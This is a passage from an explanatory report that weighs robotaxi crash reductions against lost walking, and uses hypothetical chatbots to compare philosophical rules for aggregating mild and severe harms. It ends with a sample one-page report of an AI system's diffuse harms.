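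Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American group funded by insurers, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read reports of crashes involving automated cars and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they also had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

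The results for individual cities are less certain, because the IIHS comparison included only 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The overall reduction is well established for these cars on these roads, but it may not apply to other companies' cars. Those companies do not publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

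### What a crash rate per mile leaves out

Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analyzed about 14 million Waymo trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025 and found that the cars had a passenger for only about 54% of their miles. They drove the rest empty, either waiting for requests or on the way to pick someone up.

If the rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles applies to all of Waymo's miles, with or without a passenger, Waymo has about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is about 66% fewer than people who drive their own cars, rather than 82% fewer. Compared with Uber and Lyft, the reduction stays close to 82%, because their drivers also travel more than 40% of their miles without a passenger.

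The benefit also depends on how passengers would otherwise have traveled. *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026), published by Streetsblog, which campaigns for safer streets, quotes journalist David Zipper's warning that robotaxis could lead people to take more car trips or abandon public transport. Enough extra miles would increase total crashes even if each mile were safer.

The best available figures on replaced trips come from ride-hailing with human drivers. Streetsblog's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024) describes a University of California, Davis, survey of Californians in 2018 and 2019, which found that 47% of Uber and Lyft trips replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling. Nearly 6% would not have happened without ride-hailing, and the remaining 47% or so replaced other car travel.

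The table applies these figures to robotaxis. It assumes that human drivers have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles whether or not they carry passengers. It leaves out injuries that people would have suffered while walking, cycling or using public transport.

| What a million passenger miles in robotaxis replace | Change in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft rides with the same share of empty miles | 5.9 fewer |
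| People driving their own cars | 2.6 fewer |
| People driving their own cars for 47% of the miles, and no car for the rest | 0.5 fewer |
| No car travel at all | 1.3 more |

Robotaxis would reduce injury crashes if at least a third of their passenger miles replaced private driving. Zipper's warning is correct in principle, but only a very large increase in travel would cancel the whole safety gain. Streetsblog also points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose between 2023 and 2025. They went from 2,896 to 2,907, an increase of 0.4%, not the 2.6% given in the article. Chance alone could easily produce a change that small, and the totals don't show how many injuries there would have been without robotaxis.

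### Whether robotaxis replace walking

The evidence on whether robotaxi passengers would otherwise have walked is still indirect. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* found that more trips began and ended in walkable neighborhoods with many jobs and a mix of homes and businesses. Residents of these places make more trips on foot that robotaxis could replace, but they may also be more likely to take taxis anyway.

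Abdelhalim's totals imply that the average passenger traveled about 3.4 miles. Few people would walk that far to work, although they might walk to and from a bus. Many of the trips could also have been only half a mile.

Early Waymo passengers may be replacing Uber rides rather than walks. YipitData, a company that analyzes purchase records, studied 268 established Uber customers who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Before that, they had taken 72% more Uber trips than similar customers who never used Waymo. Someone who switches from one taxi to another walks about as much as before, but later passengers may behave differently.

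To estimate the lost walking directly, researchers would have to ask robotaxi passengers what they would have done without the ride, as the Davis team did with Uber and Lyft customers. Phone step counts from before and after a service arrives would be better, because they would also include activity later in the day, such as a run that someone who rode to the station might take.

### A forecast for the San Francisco Bay Area

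*Active Transportation and Community Health Impacts of Automated Vehicle Scenarios* (Jaller, Pourrahmani and colleagues, 2020) forecasts how health would change if every car in the Bay Area drove itself. It assumes cars that can drive anywhere in any conditions, which do not yet exist.

The researchers began with a travel model from the region's transport planners. It simulates where each resident goes in a day and whether they drive, share a car, take public transport, walk or cycle. These choices depend on income, age, travel time and cost, and the model repeats the day until the choices reflect the traffic they create.

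Jaller and colleagues then changed four conditions. They doubled road capacity, because automated cars can safely drive closer together. They assumed that an hour in a car would bother people 25% less, since they could read or work, and that a mile of driving would cost 20% less. They also let people who previously could not drive because of their age or lack of a car travel by car.

In the resulting forecast, total driving rose by 10%. More people traveled alone by car, and all other ways of traveling declined. About 11% of walking and cycling trips became solo car trips. Median walking time fell from 8.2 to 7.2 minutes a day, and median cycling time from 0.4 to 0.3 minutes.

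To estimate the effect on health, the team used the Integrated Transport and Health Impact Model (ITHIM), which other researchers had already used to assess transport plans in California. For each disease, ITHIM compares the average relative risk in the population before and after people's activity changes:

change in burden = current burden × (new average risk − old average risk) ÷ old average risk

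If less walking raised the average relative risk of diabetes from 0.900 to 0.909, for example, the healthy years lost to diabetes would rise by 1%. ITHIM divides people into five groups by how active they are, because losing a minute of walking can affect an inactive person more than an active one. It covers diabetes, dementia, depression, heart disease, stroke and some cancers. Jaller and colleagues took the current burden of these diseases from the Global Burden of Disease study and adjusted it to the Bay Area.

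ITHIM estimates injuries from the miles people travel, with a separate rate for each pairing of victim and vehicle, such as a cyclist and a truck. Jaller and colleagues reduced the crash rates by 90% in their optimistic case, assuming automation would eliminate every crash due to human error. Their lower estimate of 70% allowed for software failures.

| Effect in one year | Deaths | Healthy years (DALYs) |
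|---|---|---|
| Less walking and cycling | 37 more | 773 lost |
| Particulate pollution | – | About 142 lost |
| Fewer crashes | 270–320 fewer | 12,000–14,000 gained |
| Net effect on healthy years | – | About 11,000–13,000 gained |

The diffuse harms in this forecast, lost activity and pollution, together take away about 915 healthy years, or about 7% of the gain from fewer crashes. An evaluator who reported only the crashes would slightly overstate the net benefit but would still be right that automated cars improved health overall.

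The harm looks larger in deaths than in healthy years, with the 37 deaths from lost activity equal to 12% to 14% of the deaths avoided on the roads. In the forecast, about 21 healthy years are lost for each death from inactivity, and about 44 are gained for each crash death avoided. Crashes often kill younger people, and the crash total also includes years that survivors would have spent with injuries.

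Lost walking dominated the Boston transport assessment because people there would have switched to ordinary cars, with no reduction in crash rates to offset the lost exercise.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The whole gain comes from an assumed crash reduction, which Jaller and colleagues chose before robotaxis had driven enough to test it. Later evidence supports the assumption reasonably well, since Waymo and IIHS both found about 80% fewer injury crashes. But Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and about 70% of the driving in the Bay Area forecast is on highways. This omission matters less than it might seem, because most of the predicted gain came from avoiding crashes on local roads.

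Even a much smaller safety improvement would offset the harm. By a rough calculation, automated cars would need about 10% fewer injuries per mile than human drivers. About half of that improvement would offset the extra driving, and the other half the lost activity and pollution.

The loss from inactivity would have to be 15 to 18 times as large to cancel the predicted gain. People in the forecast walk and cycle for only about 8.6 minutes a day, and lose about 1.1 of those minutes. If they stopped walking and cycling for transport altogether, and each lost minute did the same damage, the total loss would be about 6,200 healthy years, roughly half the gain. The true loss would probably be larger, because the last few minutes of activity tend to matter most.

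Several less extreme changes are also plausible. The table uses 13,000 healthy years, the middle of the estimated gain, as its starting point.

| Changed assumption | Healthy years lost | Healthy years gained | Loss as a share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 915 | 13,000 | 7% |
| People replace half the lost activity with other exercise | 530 | 13,000 | 4% |
| The activity loss is twice as large | 1,690 | 13,000 | 13% |
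| Ordinary cars become so safe that the gain halves | 915 | 6,500 | 14% |
| The activity loss doubles and the gain halves | 1,690 | 6,500 | 26% |

Jaller and colleagues warn that the forecast could underestimate the loss of physical activity, because travel models tend to miss short walks. Their model also leaves out ride-hailing and empty trips by automated cars. Empty trips would add crashes and pollution without directly changing how much anyone walks.

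Another study suggests a more serious underestimate. *Health and greenhouse gas mitigation benefits of ambitious expansion of cycling, walking* (Maizlish, Linesch and Woodcock, 2017), which also used ITHIM, estimated that raising active travel across California from 40.5 to 53.4 minutes per person per week would avoid 909 deaths a year. Scaled to the Bay Area's roughly 7 million people and a loss of about 8 minutes a week, that corresponds to about 100 deaths rather than 37. The loss in healthy years would then be about 18% of the gain from fewer crashes. This scaling is crude, partly because the California figure also includes traffic deaths and Bay Area residents already walk more than average, but it is a reason to treat the 7% as uncertain. The gain is still much larger than the harm.

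ITHIM holds other physical activity constant, but changes in that activity could move the estimate in either direction. Someone who saves ten minutes by taking a car might spend that time at the gym. Someone who stops walking to the shops might become less fit and give up weekend hikes too.

The data are also old. The travel model uses surveys from as early as 2000, the crash records cover 2006 to 2010, and the disease figures are for 2010. More people now work from home, so some of the walks in the model may already have disappeared. New human-driven cars also have better safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, so there may be fewer crashes left to prevent by the time automated cars become universal.

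### When only some people use automated cars

Universal adoption is still far away. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found in early 2026 that 5% of American adults had ever taken such a ride. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* put the share at about 7%, based on a different survey from around the same time. In the areas and years that IIHS studied, human drivers traveled about 222 billion miles, more than 4,000 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars.

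Lower adoption reduces both the harm and the gain. If a tenth of the cars were automated and each effect were a tenth as large, the Bay Area would gain about 1,300 healthy years from fewer crashes and lose about 92 from less walking, so the loss would still be 7% of the gain.

The ratio could be worse if the first users had previously walked or taken the bus. A service that achieved only 5% of the predicted safety gain from fewer crashes would save 650 healthy years. To cancel that benefit, it would have to cause about 70% of the harm that Jaller and colleagues predicted for the whole region. That is unlikely across the Bay Area, but it could happen in a neighborhood where few people own cars. An evaluator should weigh the benefits and harms for people without cars separately, because they could lose exercise while drivers receive most of the safety benefit.

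Passengers' ages matter too. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in an automated car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. Diseases of inactivity mostly affect older people, so the harm from younger passengers' lost walks may not appear for decades. But an older person who can no longer drive might use a robotaxi to visit friends or a doctor, and the crash and activity figures would not include that benefit.

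### Moving short trips back to walking and cycling

The safety gain does not require people to walk less. Jaller and colleagues also simulated automated cars in a region where people walked or cycled for more short trips. They switched either 10% or 50% of short solo car trips to walking if the trip was under 1.5 miles and to cycling if it was 1.5 to 5 miles.

Moving half of these trips to walking and cycling more than offset the harm from lost activity and pollution, while keeping most of the benefit from fewer crashes. Road deaths and injuries rose slightly compared with the original forecast, because more pedestrians and cyclists were exposed to traffic. Harm from pollution fell only slightly, because people breathe more heavily when they walk or cycle and so inhale more of the remaining particles.

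This scenario shows how much health a region could recover, but not how to persuade people to leave their cars. The study suggests protected bike lanes, better public transport, less parking and charges for driving on busy roads. Its simulation only reassigned the trips, so a city would need separate evidence on how many people each measure would persuade to switch. A 10% shift may be much easier to achieve than a 50% shift.

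Robotaxi companies could influence these choices too. In 2026 Waymo announced a program in the Bay Area that gives passengers credit when they combine its rides with public transport. The program could increase walking if people make these combined trips instead of driving their own cars, or reduce it if passengers who used to walk to the station now ride there. Waymo could find out by offering the credit to a random group of customers and comparing how they travel with how other customers do.

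### Why a national study found much larger benefits from walking

Maizlish, Rudolph and Jiang (2022) estimated in *Health Benefits of Strategies for Carbon Mitigation in US Transportation, 2017–2050* that more walking and cycling could avoid 167,000 deaths in the United States in 2050, while electric cars would avoid only 1,400. A reader who compares these figures with the Bay Area forecast might conclude that lost walking must outweigh any benefit from better cars.

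But the two studies modeled very different changes in activity. The national study assumed that Americans would walk and cycle for a median of 150 minutes a week, a large change in how they live. The Bay Area forecast involved a loss of about 8 minutes a week. The national figure also covers the whole country in a single future year, so its deaths cannot sensibly be compared with one region's without adjusting for population and age.

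The electric cars in the national study reduced pollution but did not avoid crashes through automation, while the automated cars in the Bay Area study eliminated most crashes. *Health benefits of policies to reduce carbon emissions* notes that electric cars may not reduce injuries or particles from sources other than exhaust. When Jaller and colleagues made their automated cars electric, the harm from particles increased slightly, because they assumed that heavier cars would wear down their brakes and tires more.

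A large increase in walking can therefore improve health far more than electric cars do, but automated cars prevent far more harm than a small decrease in walking causes.

### Chatbots and physical activity

Far less is known about whether chatbots change how much people move. The loneliness trials described earlier offer little evidence on this. Using a chatbot to run errands could replace some walks, but asking it for a training plan could lead someone to exercise more.

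The Bay Area forecast suggests that if 100 million people with similar health and habits each walked one minute less a day, together they would lose about 10,000 healthy years of life annually. If they each walked one minute more, they would gain about as many. Researchers could test whether AI use changes how much people walk by recording phone step counts in the next experiment that pays people to stop using AI, although detecting a difference of one minute a day would require a very large sample.

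## Weighing small harms to many against severe harms to few

In the Bay Area forecast, automated cars saved enough lives to outweigh the harm from people walking less. The choice is harder when mild harms add up to a larger total than the deaths.

Suppose a company can release one of two equally useful chatbots to 500 million people, with the same invented effects as in the earlier comparison of depression and deaths. System A gives dangerous answers that lead to the deaths of 100 people a year, each with 70 years left to live, for a loss of 7,000 healthy years. System B gives no such answers but causes 500,000 six-month episodes of mild depression, for a loss of 36,250 healthy years. Anyone who picks System A because its total is lower assumes that losses to different people can be added together, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether they can.

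### Adding up every harm

Under *full aggregation*, enough small harms can outweigh any large one, so the company should release System A. Anyone who ranks options by DALYs alone takes this view, and the disability weights determine how many small harms equal a large one. If a mild headache has a weight of 0.04, an hour of it for 15 million people takes away about as many healthy years as the death of one person with 70 years left.

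Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues in small steps that enough minor harms can be worse than a death. Some number of mutilations would be worse than one death, some larger number of slightly milder injuries would be worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive (when X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, X is worse than Z), some number of headaches must be worse than a death. A critic has to reject transitivity or find a step at which no number of the milder harms would be worse. The most likely such step is the one from death to mutilation, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone else alive.

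Norcross adds that people already accept such trades. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, and drivers would lose only convenience, yet most people do not think the government has a duty to impose one.

Norcross argues that deaths from a higher speed limit count even though nobody can identify the victims. He imagines two condemned prisoners. A computer is about to pick one at random to be spared, but an official unplugs it and both die. One more person died because of the official, even though there is no fact about which prisoner would have lived. The same applies to diffuse harms, because an episode of depression is no milder when nobody can trace it to a chatbot.

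In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) makes a similar argument about risk. Most people think it better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. Most would also rather face that risk than have a day-long headache. Together these judgments imply that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

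The main difficulty with full aggregation is that it can require one person to suffer severely so that others get trivial benefits. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury will not get worse if they wait, but the match has an hour to go. Scanlon expects readers to want Jones rescued at once. But if the viewers' disappointment adds up, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there until the match ends.

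Norcross even accepts that killing an innocent person could be permissible if it ended enough headaches. An evaluator need not accept this. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that someone can add up harms when deciding whom to save and still hold that killing is wrong.

### Comparing people one at a time

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects adding up harms across people. He imagines having enough of a drug to save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. None of the five stands to lose more than David does, so when most people say that five deaths are worse than one, he could reasonably ask for whom they are worse. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty strangers.

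His best argument is that nobody experiences the total harm. If a thousand people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine. Nobody using System B loses 36,250 healthy years. Each person who becomes depressed loses the equivalent of about 26 days, while each person System A kills loses 70 years. A company that compared the losses person by person would release System B.

Taurek does not claim that the larger individual loss must always take priority. That claim is closer to Scanlon's *contractualism*, which judges an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each person may appeal only to what the principle means for them, so nobody can object on behalf of a group.

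Comparing complaints one person at a time makes it hard to explain why numbers should ever matter. The encyclopedia gives an example based on Derek Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for one day less. The single person has a larger complaint than any one of the million, so the million would have to suffer. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that killed 10,000 people who each had 69 years left to live would be preferable to one that killed a single person who had 70.

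Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, also questioned Taurek's step from what people may do for themselves to what others may do for them. A man may be allowed to save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, but it does not follow that a bystander may make the same choice. A company choosing between chatbots is in the bystander's position.

Taurek does allow numbers to count when people agree on a policy in advance. A Coast Guard captain may sail to the crowded end of a volcanic island if everyone helped pay for the ship and nobody knew where they would be during an eruption, because a policy of saving the larger group gave each of them the best chance of rescue. But if a minority always lives at the other end, the policy does not serve them equally.

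This exception could reverse the verdict on the two chatbots. If every user faces the same risk, System A gives each of them a 1 in 5 million chance of dying in a year, an expected loss of about 7 minutes of healthy life. System B gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of mild depression, an expected loss of about 38 minutes. Before anyone knew who would suffer, every user would have reason to prefer System A. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that *ex ante contractualism*, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, fits many intuitions about such cases, though perhaps not all.

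A risk that seems to be shared equally may fall entirely on one unidentified person. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) discusses a case in which a government must either cause a man in Florida to lose his leg or release a dust cloud over 40 million Californians. The dust will kill exactly one of them, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Each Californian seems to face a tiny risk, but Steuwer argues that the person with the predisposition can object to certain death, even though nobody knows who it is. If a giant roulette wheel picked the victim instead, no particular person would be certain to die beforehand, and Steuwer would allow the risk. Michael Otsuka, who devised both cases, would protect the Californians in both.

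People harmed by a chatbot's medical advice are probably more like the Californian with the predisposition, because many of them are already ill. Suppose all 100 of System A's victims come from a million users with a serious illness. Each of those users then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, an expected loss of about two and a half days, compared with 38 minutes under System B. Like the islanders at the wrong end of the island, they could reasonably refuse System A.

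### Counting only harms of comparable severity

Many people want to save Jones but also think that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a form of *limited aggregation* that fits both judgments. Under this principle, each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Decision-makers then choose the option that satisfies the greatest total strength of the claims that count.

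Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are strong enough to count by asking what a person could permissibly do if the choice were theirs. Someone may save themselves from paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, so claims against paralysis count against a death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches do not count, however many there are. The best argument for the view is that it bases this line on what each person may reasonably put first.

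Limited aggregation also matches what many people say. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students. About 64% said that enough cases of paralysis could take priority over saving one young adult's life but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% said neither could, and only 4% said both could, as full aggregation requires. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is not representative, and a survey cannot settle an ethical question. Still, an evaluator who publishes only total harm should know that few of these respondents would set priorities by that total.

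Mild depression falls between headaches and paralysis. If a person may refuse to endure six months of it to save a stranger's life, the 500,000 episodes count. They would then probably outweigh the 100 deaths, unless each healthy year lost to death gets more than about five times as much weight because the people who die are worse off. Otherwise, the episodes do not count and the company should release System B. Scanlon's rule for rescues, which requires even moderate sacrifices to prevent something very bad, suggests releasing System B, but people will disagree about whether six months of depression is a moderate sacrifice.

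The answer would be clearer if System B instead gave each of the 500 million users about 16 hours of mild headache a year, which would also total 36,250 lost healthy years. System A would still be better under full aggregation, but limited aggregation would exclude the headaches, making System B better.

The main difficulty appears when there are more than two options. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann, 2022) discusses a choice between saving one life, preventing 100 serious injuries and preventing a million headaches. Suppose a developer has found a fault of each kind in its chatbot but has time to fix only one. Serious injuries are close enough in severity to death to count against it, and headaches are close enough to serious injuries, but headaches are too mild to count against death. The developer should then fix the injuries before the death, the headaches before the injuries,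 and the death before the headaches, so comparing the faults in pairs doesn't settle which one to fix.

When all three faults can be fixed, the headaches don't count under Voorhoeve's rule because a life is at stake, so the developer prevents the injuries. But if the fatal fault could not be fixed, the developer should prevent the headaches instead. It seems odd that the option of a repair the developer wouldn't make should change which other repair it makes. Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. A man may keep his spare room empty rather than offer it to an asylum seeker. If a friend he has promised the room to then asks for it, he may no longer leave it empty, but he may still give it to the asylum seeker. The reply shows that such a pattern can be reasonable, but a developer would still need to know every available option before ranking any two.

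Tomlin finds another problem when each group contains people with different harms. Suppose ten people with a severe impairment outweigh one person facing death. Adding ten people with a mild impairment to each side should not change the decision. But if a claim counts only when it is nearly as strong as the strongest claim on the other side, the mild impairments on the dying person's side count, because the strongest claim against them is a severe impairment. Those on the other side do not count, because the strongest claim against them is a death. The additions could therefore change the result of a close decision. Tomlin argues that comparing every claim with the strongest one overall also has unacceptable results. These problems matter in practice because the same chatbot may cause deaths, depression and minor annoyance.

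### Consent, reversibility and responsibility

A sum of healthy years is the same whether or not the people harmed agreed to the risk, but someone who knowingly takes up a risky sport has less to complain about than someone whose insurer uses a faulty algorithm. Consent is often weaker than it looks, however. Elections are weak evidence that people accepted the risks of their speed limits. Norcross notes that only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, and that children killed on the roads had no vote. Similarly, a chatbot user who accepts the terms of service has hardly agreed to a risk of depression that the developer has not measured or disclosed.

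The people an AI system harms may also receive none of its benefits. A heavy user who becomes lonely has at least had the chatbot's help, but a patient whose doctor has lost a skill by relying on AI may have gained nothing. Two systems that cause the same total harm can therefore differ in fairness.

Harm concentrated among children or people who are already ill deserves separate attention because these groups can do less to avoid it. The philosopher Stephen John, writing for Cambridge Public Health, describes a conflict in Rose's work between protecting the vulnerable and doing as much good as possible. A developer could have good reason to build a safeguard for teenagers before making a small change to a chatbot's default settings, even if the change might prevent more depression overall.

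Reversibility seems to favor System B, because people recover from mild depression. DALYs already reflect this by counting six months for an episode and 70 years for a death, so giving deaths extra weight for being permanent would count permanence twice. How soon the developer can correct a mistake is a separate consideration that may favor System A, because deaths leave transcripts and lead to lawsuits, while a small rise in depression can go unnoticed for years. If the company fixed System A after three months but took five years to discover the fault in System B, people would lose 1,750 healthy years to System A and 181,250 to System B.

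Developers sometimes blame users for ignoring a warning. Scanlon's account of responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, suggests asking whether the developer gave people a good enough chance to avoid the harm. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, city officials have to remove hazardous waste. They put up barriers and tell everyone to stay indoors, but the warnings make one resident so curious that she climbs over to look and damages her lungs. Scanlon would say she has to bear that burden, because the officials did enough to protect her and people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices.

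A critic could reply that having the choice made this resident worse off. In a variant of the case, removing the waste secretly would injure fewer people but give none of them a warning. The encyclopedia's example distinguishes the amount of harm from responsibility for it, and an evaluator should do the same. The burden estimate should include all the lung damage, even to people who ignored the warning, while the quality of the warning affects who is responsible. A developer whose own records show that dependent users dismiss its break reminders can foresee that they will keep dismissing them. Because dependence makes stopping hard, a reminder alone gives these users a poor opportunity to avoid harm.

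### Ethical criticism of the DALY

In 1997 the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson published an influential critique of the DALY. They objected to the age weighting and discounting that GBD researchers later dropped. Their broader objection was to using one number both to measure how much illness people have and to decide whom to help.

The two purposes can conflict. Suppose two people will die without treatment, each with 40 years left, and one has a disability with a weight of 0.3. Saving the person without a disability averts 40 DALYs, while saving the other averts only 28, because that person will go on living with the disability. A health service that only minimized DALYs would treat the disabled person last. An evaluator comparing AI systems can avoid this by counting the full years lost in every death, whatever the victim's prior health.

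Anand and Hanson also argued that the DALY leaves out people's circumstances, which affect the burden of an illness. Losing the use of a hand is worse for a bricklayer with no savings than for a rich retiree. Christopher Murray, who helped create the DALY, and Arnab Acharya replied that the measure treats like cases alike by considering people's health, age and sex but not their wealth. That is a good reason not to count a rich person's illness for more, but it does not show that poverty is irrelevant to who needs help most. Keeping the standard weights and estimating the burden separately for poorer people would respect both points.

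### Catastrophes of unknown probability

Deaths from System A occur at a known rate, but nobody knows the rate for a catastrophe such as an epidemic started with an AI system's help. Developers test whether a model can give that help, but these tests don't measure how many people would try, how many would get past the safeguards and obtain the materials, or how many would have succeeded without the model, so they give neither a rate nor a probability.

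Suppose the catastrophe would kill 10 million people with 40 years left each, a loss of 400 million years. If the AI system adds a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 4,000 healthy years per year. If it adds a chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 400,000. The loss from depression caused by System B, 36,250 healthy years per year, lies between the two. The two harms are equal when the added chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 11,000, so their ranking depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows well.

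Evaluators will not soon learn that probability from experience. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 a year, ten years without one would be 99% likely, and it would take about 3,000 years without one to rule the figure out with 95% confidence. Averaging the estimates does not help much either. An evaluator who gave the higher probability a 10% chance of being right and the lower one 90% would get an expected loss of 43,600 years, which is more than the loss from the depression, but nearly all of it would come from the less likely estimate.

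Expected values also don't show how the deaths are spread over time. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, it causes 100 expected deaths a year, the same as System A. But System A kills 100 people every year, while the other system kills nobody in almost all years and, very rarely, 10 million people at once. That many simultaneous deaths could overwhelm hospitals and governments and cause further losses that the 400 million years do not include, so there is good reason to treat the two systems differently.

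A developer can set a capability threshold and require stronger safeguards whenever a model reaches it, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. This avoids putting a number on the probability of catastrophe, although whoever sets the threshold has made a rough judgment about it. A developer can also budget separately for work on catastrophes and work on diffuse harms. This prevents it from spending all the money on the basis of a speculative estimate, but the split may be wasteful if one team could prevent far more harm with the next dollar. Evaluators can still use expected values to find the probability at which a decision would change, provided they publish the whole range. The same calculation applies to benefits, so a system that lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 would save an expected 4,000 healthy years.

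### How the decision rule can determine the choice

Suppose the company also has a System C, which causes fewer deaths than System A and less depression than System B but mostly harms children. The table applies three rules to the invented figures.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Episodes of mild depression | 0 | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Healthy years lost | 7,000 | 36,250 | 11,575 |
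| Share of the harm that falls on children | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Lowest total | **Chosen** | | |
| No more than 20 deaths, then lowest total | | | **Chosen** |
| Multi-criteria score out of 10 | 6.0 | **8.0, chosen** | 5.3 |

The single sum is the easiest rule to check and the hardest to manipulate once the inputs are public. It also omits everything DALYs don't measure and commits the company to full aggregation.

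To calculate the multi-criteria score, the company rates the three systems on healthy years lost, deaths, and harm to children, giving the worst system 0 and the best 10 on each. It then weights these criteria at 20%, 40% and 40%. This brings fairness into the decision, but changing the weights can produce almost any answer. System A wins with weights of 50%, 20% and 30%, and System C wins with 45%, 45% and 10%. The score also counts deaths twice, once on their own and once among the healthy years lost.

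When systems are rated against one another, adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes a fourth chatbot that is like System A but causes 1,000 deaths. System A's 100 deaths then get a milder rating. With the original weights, System A's score rises to 9.6 and System B's to 9.1, so the company would now release System A. The company can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before it knows which systems are available.

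For most releases, the best of these rules is probably to set a limit on severe failures and then choose the system with the lowest total harm. This protects people from the worst outcomes while still counting mild harms, and a company can add a capability threshold for catastrophes without estimating their probability. The rule's weakness is that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and can change which system is chosen. A limit of 100 deaths would favor System A, and a limit of 5 would favor System B.

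The company can make that choice less arbitrary by calculating how many healthy years would be lost to depression under a stricter limit on deaths. Moving from System A to System C prevents 90 deaths, or 6,300 lost years, but adds 10,875 healthy years lost to depression. That is about 1.7 years lost for each year saved, which many people would accept to prevent deaths. Moving on to System B prevents the last 10 deaths, or 700 lost years, but adds another 25,375 years lost to depression, about 36 for each year saved. Someone who rejects aggregation might still insist on System B, but most people would want a very good reason to choose it, such as evidence that all ten deaths would be of children.

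## Reporting diffuse harms beside safety scores

A company that sets a limit on deaths and then chooses the system with the lowest total harm needs figures for both deaths and slower, diffuse harms, as does anyone outside the company who wants to check that choice. Outsiders usually get the headline safety metrics and very little about the slower harms. A one-page report could show both side by side.

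### A one-page report

The page would begin with the headline metrics, each with its unit and denominator. Below them, every harm the evaluator chose to assess would get the same set of entries. The table fills in these entries for an imaginary general-purpose chatbot with 100 million users. The loneliness results come from the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI, and the programming results from Shen and Tamkin's trial. The dates are invented, and "SD" stands for standard deviation.

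| Harm | Loneliness | Programming skill not acquired | Less walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed population | 100 million users | Users learning to program, number unknown | 100 million users |
| Comparator | 14 days without AI assistants, against 1 day | Same tasks without AI | Same people without the chatbot |
| Effect (95% interval) | 0.10 SD lonelier with AI (0.01 to 0.19) | Quiz score 0.74 SD lower (0.2 to 1.3) | Unknown |
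| Strength of evidence | One randomized experiment, 625 people, uneven dropout | One randomized experiment, 52 people, immediate quiz | None |
| Estimated burden | Not yet justified | No conversion to healthy years | Unknown |
| Worst-affected group | Possibly people with older accounts | Possibly people who let AI fix their mistakes | Unknown |
| Benefit on the same pathway | Companion chatbots relieved loneliness in a one-week trial | Asking for explanations may help people learn | Unknown |
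| Next measurement | June 2027 | September 2027 | March 2027 |

The burden entry for loneliness is empty because three ways of converting the same result gave estimates ranging from 9,800 to 225,000 healthy years per 100 million users. A single figure would mostly reflect the choice of method. If a regulator insists on a burden estimate, the evaluator should give all three.

Writing zero for walking would imply that somebody had looked for an effect and found none. The evaluator can still estimate how large the harm might be. Based on the Bay Area forecast, if 100 million people each walked one minute less a day, together they would lose about 10,000 healthy years of life annually, which is enough to justify a study. If the entry still reads "unknown" after March 2027, readers can ask the company why.

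### One index or separate lines

Few people will read eight entries for each of a dozen harms. A school choosing among ten chatbots may prefer a *composite index*, which weights several measures and combines them into one number. An index is hard to ignore and makes the chatbots easy to compare, but how it ranks them can depend on the weights.

In gambling research in Victoria, low-risk gamblers ranked first of three groups for healthy years lost with the weights that Browne and colleagues published in 2016, but last with the weights from their 2022 study. The number of gamblers in each group did not change. Changing the weights also changed the ranking of AI models in ImpactBench.

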